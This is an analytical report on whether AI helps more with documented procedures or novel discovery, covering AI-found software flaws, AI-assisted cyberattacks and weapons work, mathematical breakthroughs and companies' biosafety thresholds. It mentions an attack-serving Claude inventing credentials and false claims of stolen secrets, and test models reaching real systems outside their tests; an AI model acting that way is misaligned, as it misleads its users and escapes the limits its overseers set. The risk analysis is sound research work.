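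The best evidence of more original work comes from exploiting a known flaw. Seunghyun Lee, who helped create the set of 41 browser flaws, had discussed a plan of attack with another specialist, but they dismissed it as too complex. Cheng and colleagues quote Lee as saying that Mythos Preview carried out this plan without any public information about the technique. The model evidently didn't copy a published procedure, though two people had already thought of the plan.

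Both accounts can be true, because one is about the result and the other is about the method. The individual flaws were undocumented, so finding them counts against the strong form of the hypothesis, assuming that people would find more flaws with the model than without it. The weak form could still hold if "documented" refers to kinds of flaw rather than individual flaws. A good test would compare AI's success on common and rare kinds of flaw that are equally easy to check. A model that can find only familiar kinds of flaw is still dangerous, because a zero-day of a familiar kind has no fix when an attacker first uses it.

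### The part played by automatic checking

Memory-safety flaws are unusually easy to verify because tools called sanitizers stop a program and report an error when it misuses memory. An agent therefore gets immediate feedback on whether an input triggered a flaw.

Checking matters even more when most attempts fail. Suppose an agent finds a real flaw in 1% of its runs and reports a false one in 20% of the others. In 1,000 runs, it will report about 10 real flaws and 198 false ones. An expert who needs a day to check each report will take most of a year, but the agent is immediately useful if a sanitizer can do the checking.

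The numbers in this example are invented, but the share of valid reports also varies in practice. Carlini and colleagues sent Firefox's makers 112 reports of flaws from Opus 4.6, and all of them were valid. According to Lbath and colleagues, the maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, found most AI-written reports invalid in 2025, and only about 5% of the project's reports that year were valid. By 2026 he was describing a large volume of high-quality AI-written reports.

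AI's success with zero-days therefore supports the verifiability explanation. But ease of checking cannot be the whole explanation, because hiding information about a flaw usually lowered success even when the check stayed the same. Hiding it made much less difference to the best models of 2026 than to GPT-4.

Sanitizers also miss many kinds of flaw. A program that lets the wrong person read a file may run normally, and Shi and colleagues note that such logic errors need a different kind of check. Even when a program crashes, an attacker may not be able to exploit the flaw. AI may be much worse at finding flaws that cause no crash, but measuring this at scale would often require experts to judge the reports by hand, which is slow and expensive, as it is when grading biological plans.

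## How attackers have used AI

Tests measure what models can do, so evidence of how attackers use them comes mainly from AI companies, which can see misuse of their models, and from government agencies, which hear from victims. Both report that attackers have mostly used AI to apply known methods faster and against more targets. A few have also used it on flaws that nobody had published.

### A largely automated espionage campaign

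In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic describes how a group used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsors the group. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, while Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the hands-on work.

The attackers relied mostly on freely available security-testing tools rather than new malware, and the break-ins followed documented methods. Having an AI agent run those tools was new, but the attackers came up with that idea themselves.

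Claude also made up usernames and passwords and claimed to have extracted secrets that were already public, according to the accountancy body ICAEW. An attacker can check a password by trying it, but working out whether a document is secret may take a person some time.

Less than a year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported the same way of working among every class of attacker the company investigated. The report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, went from one stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Another criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days by repeating one successful method with small changes rather than discovering new ones.

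Anthropic concluded that none of these operations depended on an entirely new technique. The operations had become cheaper because AI now did work that used to need a skilled team.

### Faster and cheaper rather than novel

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) came to a similar conclusion in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* on November 24, 2026. It had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The NCSC thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks.

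It still described the attackers' tools as an uplift in capability. The tools are faster and more thorough than people working without them, learn immediately from failed attempts and cost little to run. An agent can find an exposed password in minutes when it might once have gone unnoticed for years. That speed can make a weakness serious when it used to be harmless in practice, even though the method is old.

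The most prominent of these tools is ARTEX, which lets a language model carry out most stages of an attack. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that the FBI believes ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex attacks on several targets at once. That would be substantial uplift for novices, but the FBI was describing what it had seen and did not compare novices with and without the tool.

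Hackers attacked the European Commission and other victims with a publicly available AI tool, which the news outlet POLITICO identified as ARTEX. The attack reportedly disrupted payroll and other staff services for more than ten days (Martin, 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*). The Commission took several services offline to protect them, which may account for part of the disruption. Investigators found no evidence of a data breach affecting staff broadly.

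These attacks match part of an earlier forecast by the NCSC, which said AI would almost certainly make attackers better at exploiting known flaws by 2027. The agency also expected the most significant development to be the use of AI to discover flaws and work out how to exploit them, but there is much less public evidence of attackers doing that.

### Attacks on undocumented flaws

In May 2026, Google announced that it had for the first time found a zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. SecurityWeek reports that the attacker was a prominent cybercrime group and that Google worked with the software's maker to prevent mass exploitation.

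Some news coverage was more definite than Google's announcement. Google wrote in *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* that it may have prevented the attack, but the headline of The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* says that Google stopped it before it started.

Anthropic describes two more cases. In one, a Chinese-speaking group ran AI agents around the clock to look for flaws. The agents found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product, which the group confirmed in its own laboratory. They also found more than a dozen possible zero-days in network equipment in one month. The group tried to break into the same kinds of equipment at several government organisations, but Anthropic does not say whether the group used the new flaws or succeeded.

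In the other case, a politically motivated, French-speaking hacker exploited an undocumented flaw in website software. Claude helped develop the exploit, which worked on at least four sites. Anthropic does not say whether Claude or the hacker found the flaw.

| Attacker | Did AI find the flaw? | Did the attacker use it on victims? |
|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime group | Unclear, but Google believes AI helped develop the exploit | Google may have prevented it |
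| Chinese-speaking group | Yes | Unclear |
| French-speaking hacktivist | Unclear | Yes, on at least four websites |

None of the three cases clearly shows an attacker breaking into a victim's system through a flaw that AI had found. But the Chinese-speaking group's research is good evidence against the strong form of the hypothesis, because its agents kept working on undocumented flaws while their owners were away. At least two members were undergraduates, but they studied computing and one had interned at a security company, so they were not complete novices.

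These cases are compatible with Anthropic's conclusion that no attack used an entirely new technique, because a new flaw can be of a familiar kind. Attack records often don't allow a clear distinction between known and new. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the attacker simply asked an agent to find a way in. Within 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a flaw of a kind that programmers have written about for decades. Quite possibly nobody had reported this flaw before, so the attack could count as either a documented method or a small discovery.

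### Software for weapons

Anthropic also found six cases of people using Claude for work on conventional weapons.

| Who was involved | What they attempted | What is known of the result |
|---|---|---|
| A group in northern Yemen | Guidance software for rockets and missiles | One rocket test, which appears to have failed |
| A user in China | Plans for a system to intercept torpedoes | A proposal of more than 200 pages |
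| Freelancers in Russia | Software for a swarm of attack drones | Tests in simulation, with some code loaded onto real circuit boards |
| A defence researcher in China | Software for planning attacks on air defences | Twelve versions of the software |
| A procurement manager in Russia | Buying goods with military and civilian uses | Requests to suppliers and official purchasing documents |
| A defence writer in China | Gathering public information about foreign energy weapons | Briefings for officials, including a 23-page report |

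The Yemeni group is the only one known to have tested a weapon in the field. The test apparently failed, and within hours the group's members were asking Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that they produced a working weapon, but it could see only part of their programme.

In the four cases of weapons design, the users already had expertise and access to hardware, and used AI mainly in place of programmers and technical writers. This differs from the usual pictures of a novice learning to make a known weapon and an expert getting a new idea from a model. Most of the software was for existing kinds of weapon, though the Russian freelancers wanted drones that could choose targets and attack without a human decision.

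The cases suggest that AI can help trained people with documented work they could in principle do themselves. Anthropic thinks the designer of the torpedo system saved time, but nobody measured how long the work would have taken without Claude.

### Research with more than one use

Anthropic's five biology cases are harder to interpret. They involve working scientists whose research could contribute to medicine or weapons, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. It also says the cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat from people using Claude.

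One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about experiments on a dangerous virus, but Anthropic's safeguards confined the work to its weakest models. Anthropic judged the help limited and mainly clerical. In another case, the more capable Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and experimental design. Drafting a proposal is closer to new work than following a published procedure, but a plausible proposal is still far from a discovery.

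Two other cases involved designing new compounds that could become either medicines or poisons. Anthropic's biological safety filter mostly did not cover this work, because the company had built it to stop novices getting help with known weapons. A safeguard based on the assumption that uplift concentrates on documented procedures can therefore fail to cover skilled people doing original research. Anthropic's newer models, such as Claude Fable 5, have broader restrictions.

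Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to state institutions that it considers adversarial and found about 35 research projects. Most were ordinary civilian work, and only some had notable potential for misuse.

### Why the record may mislead

Even a complete list of attacks would not show where uplift is greatest, because most attackers used known methods before they had AI. Suppose attackers carry out 1,000 attacks on known flaws and 10 on unknown ones in one year, and these numbers rise to 3,000 and 60 after they adopt AI. About 98% of attacks still use known flaws, but those attacks have tripled while attacks on unknown flaws have grown sixfold. So the NCSC's finding does not by itself support the hypothesis. Testing it would require knowing how much each kind of attack had grown and how much of that growth AI caused.

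Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm attackers cause with AI than without it, in speed, scale and depth. Its account also lacks a comparison group, so its investigators have to judge what each attacker could have done without AI.

The list of real attacks is also far from complete. An AI company sees only its own users, and may lose track of them once they move to another company's model or a downloaded one. Government agencies can learn about attacks by these users from victims, but they seldom see the attacker's conversations with the model, so they may not know what the AI contributed. The FBI's December 2026 notice on automated attacks named no victims and gave no incident count, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026).

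Detected attackers may also be clumsier than the rest. The NCSC says current AI attack tools are noisy and therefore easy to spot, but warns that future ones may not be. An attack through an unknown flaw can be much harder to notice, since defenders do not know what to look for. If defenders detected half of all attacks on known flaws but only one in twenty attacks on unknown ones, their records would heavily overrepresent attacks on known flaws.

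Classification can add to this bias. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) summarizes a study of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity. The most common use of AI was making attack tools such as malware, which 67.3% of the accounts did. Anthropic compared the users' behaviour with a list of known techniques, which is sensible for describing attacks but makes new ones hard to notice.

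The choice of which cases to publish probably creates a bias in the opposite direction, toward novel attacks. Anthropic says its September 2026 cases are not typical, and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. Most still relied on familiar methods, which supports the NCSC's view more strongly than the same result from a random sample would. However, this selection can't correct for attacks that Anthropic never detected.

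Attackers may also prefer old methods when new ones are available. Finding an unknown flaw takes time and money, and attackers have little reason to look for one if the target has left a password exposed or failed to install a fix. AI agents have often used easy methods too. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that during security tests in the summer of 2026, models from four leading companies reached real systems outside the tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. If defenders fixed the easy weaknesses, attackers would have more reason to look for new ones.

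Attacks using AI-found flaws may also be scarce partly because safeguards and restricted access kept attackers from using the most capable models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, whose safeguards greatly limit harmful use. All the cyberattacks it described involved weaker Claude models. The strongest evidence that AI can find zero-days comes from Mythos Preview, which attackers could not freely use. Such attacks could become more common as models that anyone can download catch up.

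## The public record of AI discoveries

Mathematicians, scientists and software developers usually publish what they find, so their records are a better place to look for AI discoveries than those of people who attack computer systems, who usually hide their findings. By late 2026, AI had helped people find many things that nobody had documented, mostly in fields where answers are easy to check.

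### Doubts in 2025

As recently as 2025, well-informed people doubted that language models had discovered anything. In April of that year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that models had memorized almost every known fact but had not, as far as Patel knew, "made a single new discovery". Cole Wyeth claimed in an online essay that language models had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights" in any area of science. In Wyeth's view, they could solve unfamiliar problems with standard methods but could not do original research.

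The AI researcher Abram Demski asked readers for counterexamples to Wyeth's claim. He had heard of a chemist who was stuck on one step of a synthesis until a model suggested a change that worked. The chemist searched for the idea online and could not find it. One reader mentioned FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model wrote millions of programs, a few of which found a record-breaking solution to a problem in combinatorics. Wyeth's claim was therefore probably too strong even then, though readers disagreed about what counts as an insight.

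RAND's commentary *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (June 2025) takes a more moderate position. Its author had found no case of a language model producing a new conceptual idea, as opposed to a computation, and correctly expected mathematics to come first because computers can check proofs. The author also doubted that an indisputable AI discovery would come soon, but one came 17 months later.

### More software flaws found

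In *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), METR compared the rate of public discoveries before and after January 2026, using data up to early August. It counted discoveries whether or not anyone credited AI, since people may use AI without mentioning it. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

The clearest change was in software flaws.

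| Software | Flaws published in 2025 | Flaws published in 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39 by August 5 | About 11 times |
| curl (data transfer) | 9 | 36 by June 24 | About 8 times |
| Firefox (browser) | 210 | 342 by August 4 | About 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by August 11 | About 2.5 times |

AI clearly contributed to the rise in flaws found in OpenSSL. METR confirmed that AI had found 18 of the 39 flaws, and another 9 came from finders who have links to AI but whose methods are unknown. Even without those 27, OpenSSL would have had twice as many flaws in seven months as in all of 2025. Only 26 of Microsoft's 1,927 flaws were credited even partly to AI. Many finders may have used AI without saying so, but companies may also have spent more on traditional security work because they feared AI-assisted attacks.

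The danger has probably grown less than these numbers have, because the more severe kinds of flaw generally increased more slowly. In curl, 12 of the 15 AI-linked flaws were low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21.

The security company VulnCheck recorded 10% more flaws that attackers are known to have exploited in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, while the number of published flaws rose by 45%. The ratio of exploited to published flaws therefore fell by about a quarter.

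This may mean that AI has so far helped defenders find flaws more than it has helped attackers use them. But attackers often exploit a flaw months or years after its publication, so VulnCheck considers it too early to tell.

### Mathematics and optimization

METR judged that mathematical discovery had probably accelerated too, but found this harder to measure. Researchers posted 743 papers on combinatorics to the main preprint site in July 2026, about twice as many as in January. Some of those papers may be trivial, so a better measure is progress on lists of open problems that mathematicians drew up in advance. By August, AI had helped solve two problems from such lists and half of a third. One was the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when certain algebraic functions can be reversed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and a Claude model found a counterexample.

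Progress was uneven, however. A list of 78 problems in computational geometry showed no acceleration, and none of its 17 solutions credited AI.

METR found no clear acceleration in optimization, or making an existing process faster or more efficient. It tracked seven long-running series, including a chess program, methods for training small AI models, and software for planning and scheduling problems. AI contributed to some of them, but not enough to change the trend. The chess program Stockfish has improved by about 50 rating points a year since 2013, and its only change credited to a language model made it 0.6% faster. An AI system set a record in a contest to train an image-recognition model quickly, cutting the time by about 23%, but an improvement of that size was not unusual for the contest.

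This surprised METR because researchers had reported in January that a simple AI method beat the best known results for all five optimization problems they tried, at trivial cost.

### Refuting two assumptions about algorithms

The most famous AI results came after METR's August data. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* describes the first, a September proof by OpenAI's model that the equations for moving fluids can break down. The proof settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize.

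In October, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two long-standing assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers, so doubling the list quadruples the work. All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) is the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps for n points. After decades of small improvements, many computer scientists assumed that nobody could lower either exponent, and they used this assumption to argue that many other problems were hard too.

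Claude discovered an algorithm that lowers both exponents. Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it, bringing the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a list of a billion numbers, that would save less than 2% of the steps, even ignoring any extra overhead. The result matters because it removes the basis for a large body of theory.

The algorithm combines existing ideas. Other researchers had already reduced both problems to multiplying two tables of numbers when only some entries in the answer matter. Standard fast methods calculate every entry. Claude's algorithm modifies one such method, published by Don Coppersmith in 1982, to skip the operations that contribute only to unwanted entries. This would save little with most fast methods, but Coppersmith's uses an earlier formula whose structure suits the change particularly well. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried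 similar approaches with other formulas and failed.

Among the four grades of novelty, this is a novel discovery made by combining published ideas. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) came out the same month. Except for Alman and Vassilevska Williams's paper, the works it cites date from 1981 to 2024, so the main ideas had been available to human experts for some time. Claude's contribution was to see which of them would work together and how.

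### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It states that certain inputs for which a function equals zero all lie on one line. If this is true, mathematicians can estimate much more precisely how many prime numbers are below any given number.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that an employee had asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. The model failed to prove it, but raised the share of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros known to lie on the critical line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. The employee was not a mathematician and left every mathematical choice to the model. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), the model generated more than 600 initial ideas and coordinated about sixty other agents. Mathematicians then condensed the argument,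 and reviewers checked it for gaps.

This is strong evidence that a novice can obtain a novel discovery with AI, because someone with no mathematical training would have had almost no chance of proving the result with the internet alone. But the employee had access to an unreleased model and a lot of computing power, and relied on experts to review the proof.

On November 20, Alpöge released the full proof, 17 million lines written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The next day, the developers and users of Lean certified that the proof was correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published on the Lean community blog.

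Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes an account of the work by Alpöge, an expert who made important contributions to it. Alpöge planned to combine two quite different ideas from a simplified version of the problem, and steered the work towards a similar situation in the real one. Near the end, Claude "far outpaced" him. The account suggests that an expert got large uplift on a problem nobody had solved, which contradicts the strong form of the claim that uplift concentrates on well-documented procedures.

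The proof's originality is harder to judge. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying in March that a solution would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. Alpöge's description fits the second better. He says the argument derives from an older proof of a related result, though he calls one of the two ideas he combined "new and shocking".

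*On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Liu, 2026) presents a conventional written version of the proof that is more than 500 pages long and relies only on results from the existing literature. Like nearly all proofs, it builds on a vast literature.

Mathematicians will need time to judge the ideas properly. McBurnett notes in *After the heroes* (2026) that no human has read all 17 million lines, and quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

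These results refute the strong form of the hypothesis but not the weak form. Number theory and the theory of algorithms are exceptionally well documented, and AI might contribute much less in a field with fewer published ideas to combine.

### A new attack and a faster old one

Two results in cryptography show why a novel discovery is not always the more serious threat. HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge, had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, before anyone had deployed it.

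RSA, an old encryption method, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime factors of a very large number. The public record for factoring an RSA challenge number had stood at 250 digits since 2020. In September 2026, people working with AI coding agents raised it to 260 digits and, 16 days later, to 270. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (September 2026), the agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors and used otherwise idle machines.

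The attack on HAWK was new, whereas the RSA records came from better engineering of a documented method. The HAWK attack put no users at risk, but the engineer behind the second RSA record warned that many organisations with large numbers of graphics processors could now break 1024-bit keys (about 308 digits).

### An improved laboratory procedure

Biology has no equivalent of Lean, so researchers have to confirm discoveries by experiment. In OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), GPT-5 suggested changes to a standard procedure for copying DNA, and scientists tested them on harmless material. They gave the model their measurements but no other guidance. The best version produced 79 times as many correct copies as the standard procedure from the same amount of starting material.

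OpenAI's data show that a simple change in how the scientists handled the material improved the yield 36-fold, while the novel mechanism that GPT-5 introduced improved it only 2.6-fold by itself. These data do not support OpenAI's summary, which attributes the 79-fold gain to the new mechanism.

Both changes built on published work. OpenAI acknowledges that scientists had already studied the components of the new mechanism and had reported something similar to the handling change, but as far as it knows, nobody had combined those components into a practical method. It doesn't expect the new mechanism to replace the standard procedure for most purposes, because the standard one is simpler and more robust.

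The experiment therefore confirms that a model can find useful improvements that nobody has published, but finding them was closer to adapting and combining existing methods than to inventing a new one. The experiment did not measure uplift, because no group of biologists tried to improve the same procedure without AI.

The results were unusually easy to check for a biology task. Each experiment took one or two days and produced a number to improve, like the chemical yield that GPT-5.4 raised in June 2026. Mythos 5.1 seldom produced new biological ideas when experts asked for ones that had no such quick test.

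### Does ease of checking predict discovery?

The verifiability explanation fits the results in mathematics and software well. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent program checked the entire proof in less than 28 minutes. Documentation alone explains these results less well, because biology also has an enormous literature but has produced no AI discovery as celebrated.

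METR's data cannot fairly test this explanation, however, because they include no series for biology or chemistry. As METR points out, most scientific work cannot be judged by a single number, and the problems that can be generally take little work to check. Discoveries that take a lot of work to check might also have become more common without being counted.

The optimization results are a more serious problem for the idea that ease of checking is enough to speed up discovery. An independent tester measures each version of Stockfish by playing 20,000 games against a fixed opponent, and a clock can measure how long a model takes to train. These tasks meet nearly all of Wei's conditions for easy progress, because people agree on the goal, checking takes little effort, and every small improvement is visible. If ease of checking were enough, discovery should have accelerated on them too.

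METR offers four possible explanations for why some fields accelerated more than others:

- People may have spent much more on using AI to find software flaws. Anthropic alone pledged up to $100 million in Mythos Preview credits for finding and fixing them.
- Models may be better at some kinds of task than others, because of the nature of the task or because developers trained them more on it.
- Companies may keep some discoveries secret, especially ways to make AI itself more efficient.
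- Some fields have poor data, which can hide an acceleration.

Secrecy is a plausible explanation for AI research. Google DeepMind has said that its AI system AlphaEvolve made one important operation in training its models 23% faster, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-5.6 Sol helped make its models generate text more than 15% more efficiently. Neither gain appears in METR's series. But secrecy does not explain the steady progress of Stockfish, which is open source. Poor data probably matters for some of the other series, since one has only one new measurement a year and another has had no new record since 2023.

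Another possible reason is that easy checking also helps people who work without AI. Programmers have tested changes to Stockfish for more than a decade, so they have probably found most of the easy improvements. Old software, by contrast, contains a great deal of code that nobody has examined closely.

The number of reported discoveries also depends on how many targets are available. Suppose AI can beat the best human result on 1 in 100 problems that are easy to check. If people try it on 10,000 pieces of software, they will report about 100 discoveries. If they try it on seven famous optimization contests, they have a 93% chance of reporting none. When results are easy to check, people can try AI on many problems and keep only the successes, but AI may still fail on any particular problem.

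Results from AlphaEvolve support this explanation. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), mathematicians tried the system on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known solution for 23, matched it for 36, and did worse on the other 8. AI can therefore make small improvements on many problems without changing the trend on the few that METR tracks.

Results can also be harder to verify than they look. A computer can confirm that a formal proof is valid, but someone still has to check that it proves the intended statement. Experts had already checked Mathlib's formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, but new results often lack a checked statement. *Primes between 8th powers?* (2026) warns that automatic translation from English into Lean is not always reliable. It also reports that about 42% of the 722 manuscripts OpenAI released in October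 came with formal proofs, and that by the middle of that month OpenAI had withdrawn at least 3 and corrected 12.

Even the checking programs can have mistakes. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models found several bugs in Lean's proof checkers in 2026, which led him to write a checker with a mathematical proof of its own reliability. That checker was among those that accepted the Riemann proof. AI's success in mathematics may not carry over to fields without such programs. Williams also questions whether the ability to solve the hardest mathematical problems extends far beyond mathematics and coding.

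### Why success stories mislead

People tend to publish AI's successes and leave out its failures. The AlphaEvolve project is unusual in reporting how many problems the system attempted. A report on only its 23 improvements would have made the system look much more reliable than it was. Successes can also take a lot of effort. The August work on the Riemann hypothesis, for example, began with 600 ideas.

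Picking the best of many noisy results creates a further bias. Suppose a baker tries 44 equally good recipes once each, and chance typically moves the ratings up or down by 20%. The top recipe will seem about 44% better than average purely by luck. OpenAI's laboratory project faced this problem because the scientists at first measured each of 44 reactions only once. When they retested the best eight, many had smaller effects the second time. OpenAI based its final figures on repeated experiments, which largely avoids the problem, but reporting only the first measurements would have exaggerated GPT-5's achievement.

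People also choose the problems that AI works on. One person who replied to Demski suspected that researchers who reported impressive results in 2025 had picked problems they already knew had satisfying solutions, and had given the AI many clues. METR notes that expertise can enter through the choice of problem, the training of the model and the checking of its answers, even when the prompt contains none.

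The Riemann hypothesis is less open to this objection because people had named it long in advance as a test of AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, makes this argument in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. He writes that before the proof, one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to be easier for it. Few people expected the proof so soon. According to Williams, forecasters with strong records had given only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026.

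Even this case doesn't show how much AI added, because nobody knows what mathematicians would have achieved without it. Alessandro Maria Masullo had been working on a separate proof without AI, and shared a draft of about 900 pages with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. Masullo says the draft still has problems and is far from ready. If he eventually succeeds, AI will have led to a proof sooner, but mathematicians could have found one without it.

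METR's counts avoid some of these biases by including every public discovery of a given kind, but they have no control group either. In 2024, mathematicians also appear to have solved more of the problems posed by Paul Erdős, and METR does not know whether AI contributed. Researchers could test this more reliably by fixing a list of unsolved problems in advance, giving matched problems to experts with and without AI, and publishing every attempt.

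## Which risk thresholds to monitor

AI companies use capability thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. For chemical and biological weapons, several companies separate help with known weapons from help with new ones, much like the distinction between well-documented procedures and novel discovery. Where uplift concentrates therefore affects which tests companies run, whom they recruit, and how early they would notice a dangerous model.

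### How companies define their thresholds

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on July 8, 2026, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses CB-1, the known-threat threshold, if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use potentially catastrophic weapons. It crosses CB-2, the novel-threat threshold, if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce expertise that now limits the development of new ones.

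CB-2's footnotes specify that the weapon must be capable of harm comparable to that of COVID-19 or worse. The team using the model might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. The model must enable this team to do the entire job, from design to use, which would require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists if only the best AI models of 2023 were available.

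The wording of other companies' thresholds comes from *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, a comparison by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The comparison was accurate in May 2025, but companies may have revised their thresholds since.

| Threshold | Whom the AI helps | Kind of threat |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 (2026) | People with basic technical backgrounds | Known |
| Anthropic CB-2 (2026) | Well-resourced teams | Novel |
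| OpenAI High | Novices with basic relevant training | Known |
| OpenAI Critical | Experts | Novel and highly dangerous |
| OpenAI Critical (alternative) | Nobody, because the AI does the work itself | Known or novel |
| Google DeepMind's critical capability level | People with few resources | Either |
| Amazon and Meta | People with limited skill | Either |
| Microsoft Medium | Experts | Known |
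| Microsoft High | Experts, or people with medium skill | Novel for experts, known for the others |
| Microsoft Critical | Experts, or people with low skill | Novel and highly dangerous for experts, known for the others |

None of these thresholds depends on novelty alone. Google DeepMind's, Amazon's and Meta's depend on the user's skill or resources, and the rest combine skill with novelty. These nearly always pair unskilled people with known threats and experts with novel ones, which leaves gaps. For example, a model that helped experts produce a known weapon much faster would fit only Microsoft's Medium level. Microsoft also assigns the same level to an expert developing a new threat and a moderately skilled person developing a known one, so its framework doesn't imply that either comes first.

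Nearly all the definitions also depend on a word such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Frontier Model Forum accepts that companies have to judge for themselves what such words mean. The companies also use different baselines. OpenAI compared its models with the tools available in 2021, and Amazon with whatever else was publicly available. Using a fixed year as the baseline keeps uplift from appearing to shrink as everyone's tools improve, but the comparison becomes less realistic over time.

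### A narrower definition of novel-weapon risk

Anthropic has changed its novel-threat threshold as its models have approached it. In March 2025 the threshold covered models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes by designing new weapons, greatly speeding up existing processes, or dramatically lowering technical barriers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a later version covered AI that could "significantly help" attackers. Under the current wording, from May 2026, AI meets the threshold only if it can substitute for scarce experts.

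Anthropic calls the May change a clarification. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reproduces a passage from the Claude Opus 4.8 system card in which the company argues that its past reasons for judging models below the threshold would also hold under the new definition. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz objects that the new definition covers only whether a model can replace scarce expertise and leaves out other ways it could help.

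The objection is a good one, because recent models have improved most clearly on speed. Teams using Mythos 5.2 finished in about two days what graders thought would take 15 days without it. A similar speed-up in a weapons programme could have counted towards the threshold under the 2025 wording, but under the current wording it counts only if it also lets the team do without a world-leading specialist.

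The Next Web also reports that in its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic accepted that its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift, but concluded that the models do not meet the new threshold. That conclusion would have been much harder to reach under the "significantly help" wording. Anthropic has argued that the wording makes no difference, but that argument covered system cards written before Mythos 5. If the company judged each new model by both definitions, outsiders could see how much its conclusion depends on the wording.

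### Will models cross the known-threat thresholds first?

The usual argument for concentrating on known threats has three premises. First, models learn documented procedures best, so they will help with known weapons before new ones. Second, many more people have basic training than rare expertise, so helping novices creates more potential attackers than helping experts. Third, companies should watch most closely the threshold that models will cross first.

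Anthropic's record seems to support the first premise. It has applied safeguards for known weapons to its leading models since Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and 18 months later it judged that Mythos 5.2 was still below CB-2. But Anthropic has not shown that any model is above CB-1. It "conservatively" treats Mythos 5.1 as above that threshold because it can't confidently say otherwise. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology planning tasks, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable, and 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, where experts average about 0.22. These are written tests, and in the Active Site laboratory trial, models from mid-2025 did not measurably raise novices' completion rate.

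The two thresholds have different standards of proof. If Anthropic can't rule out that a model is above CB-1, it assumes the model is, but it considers a model below CB-2 as long as the model has important weaknesses. CB-1 also requires only significant help, whereas CB-2 requires the model to replace a specialist. Under these rules, models would probably appear to cross CB-1 first even if they helped equally with known and novel weapons.

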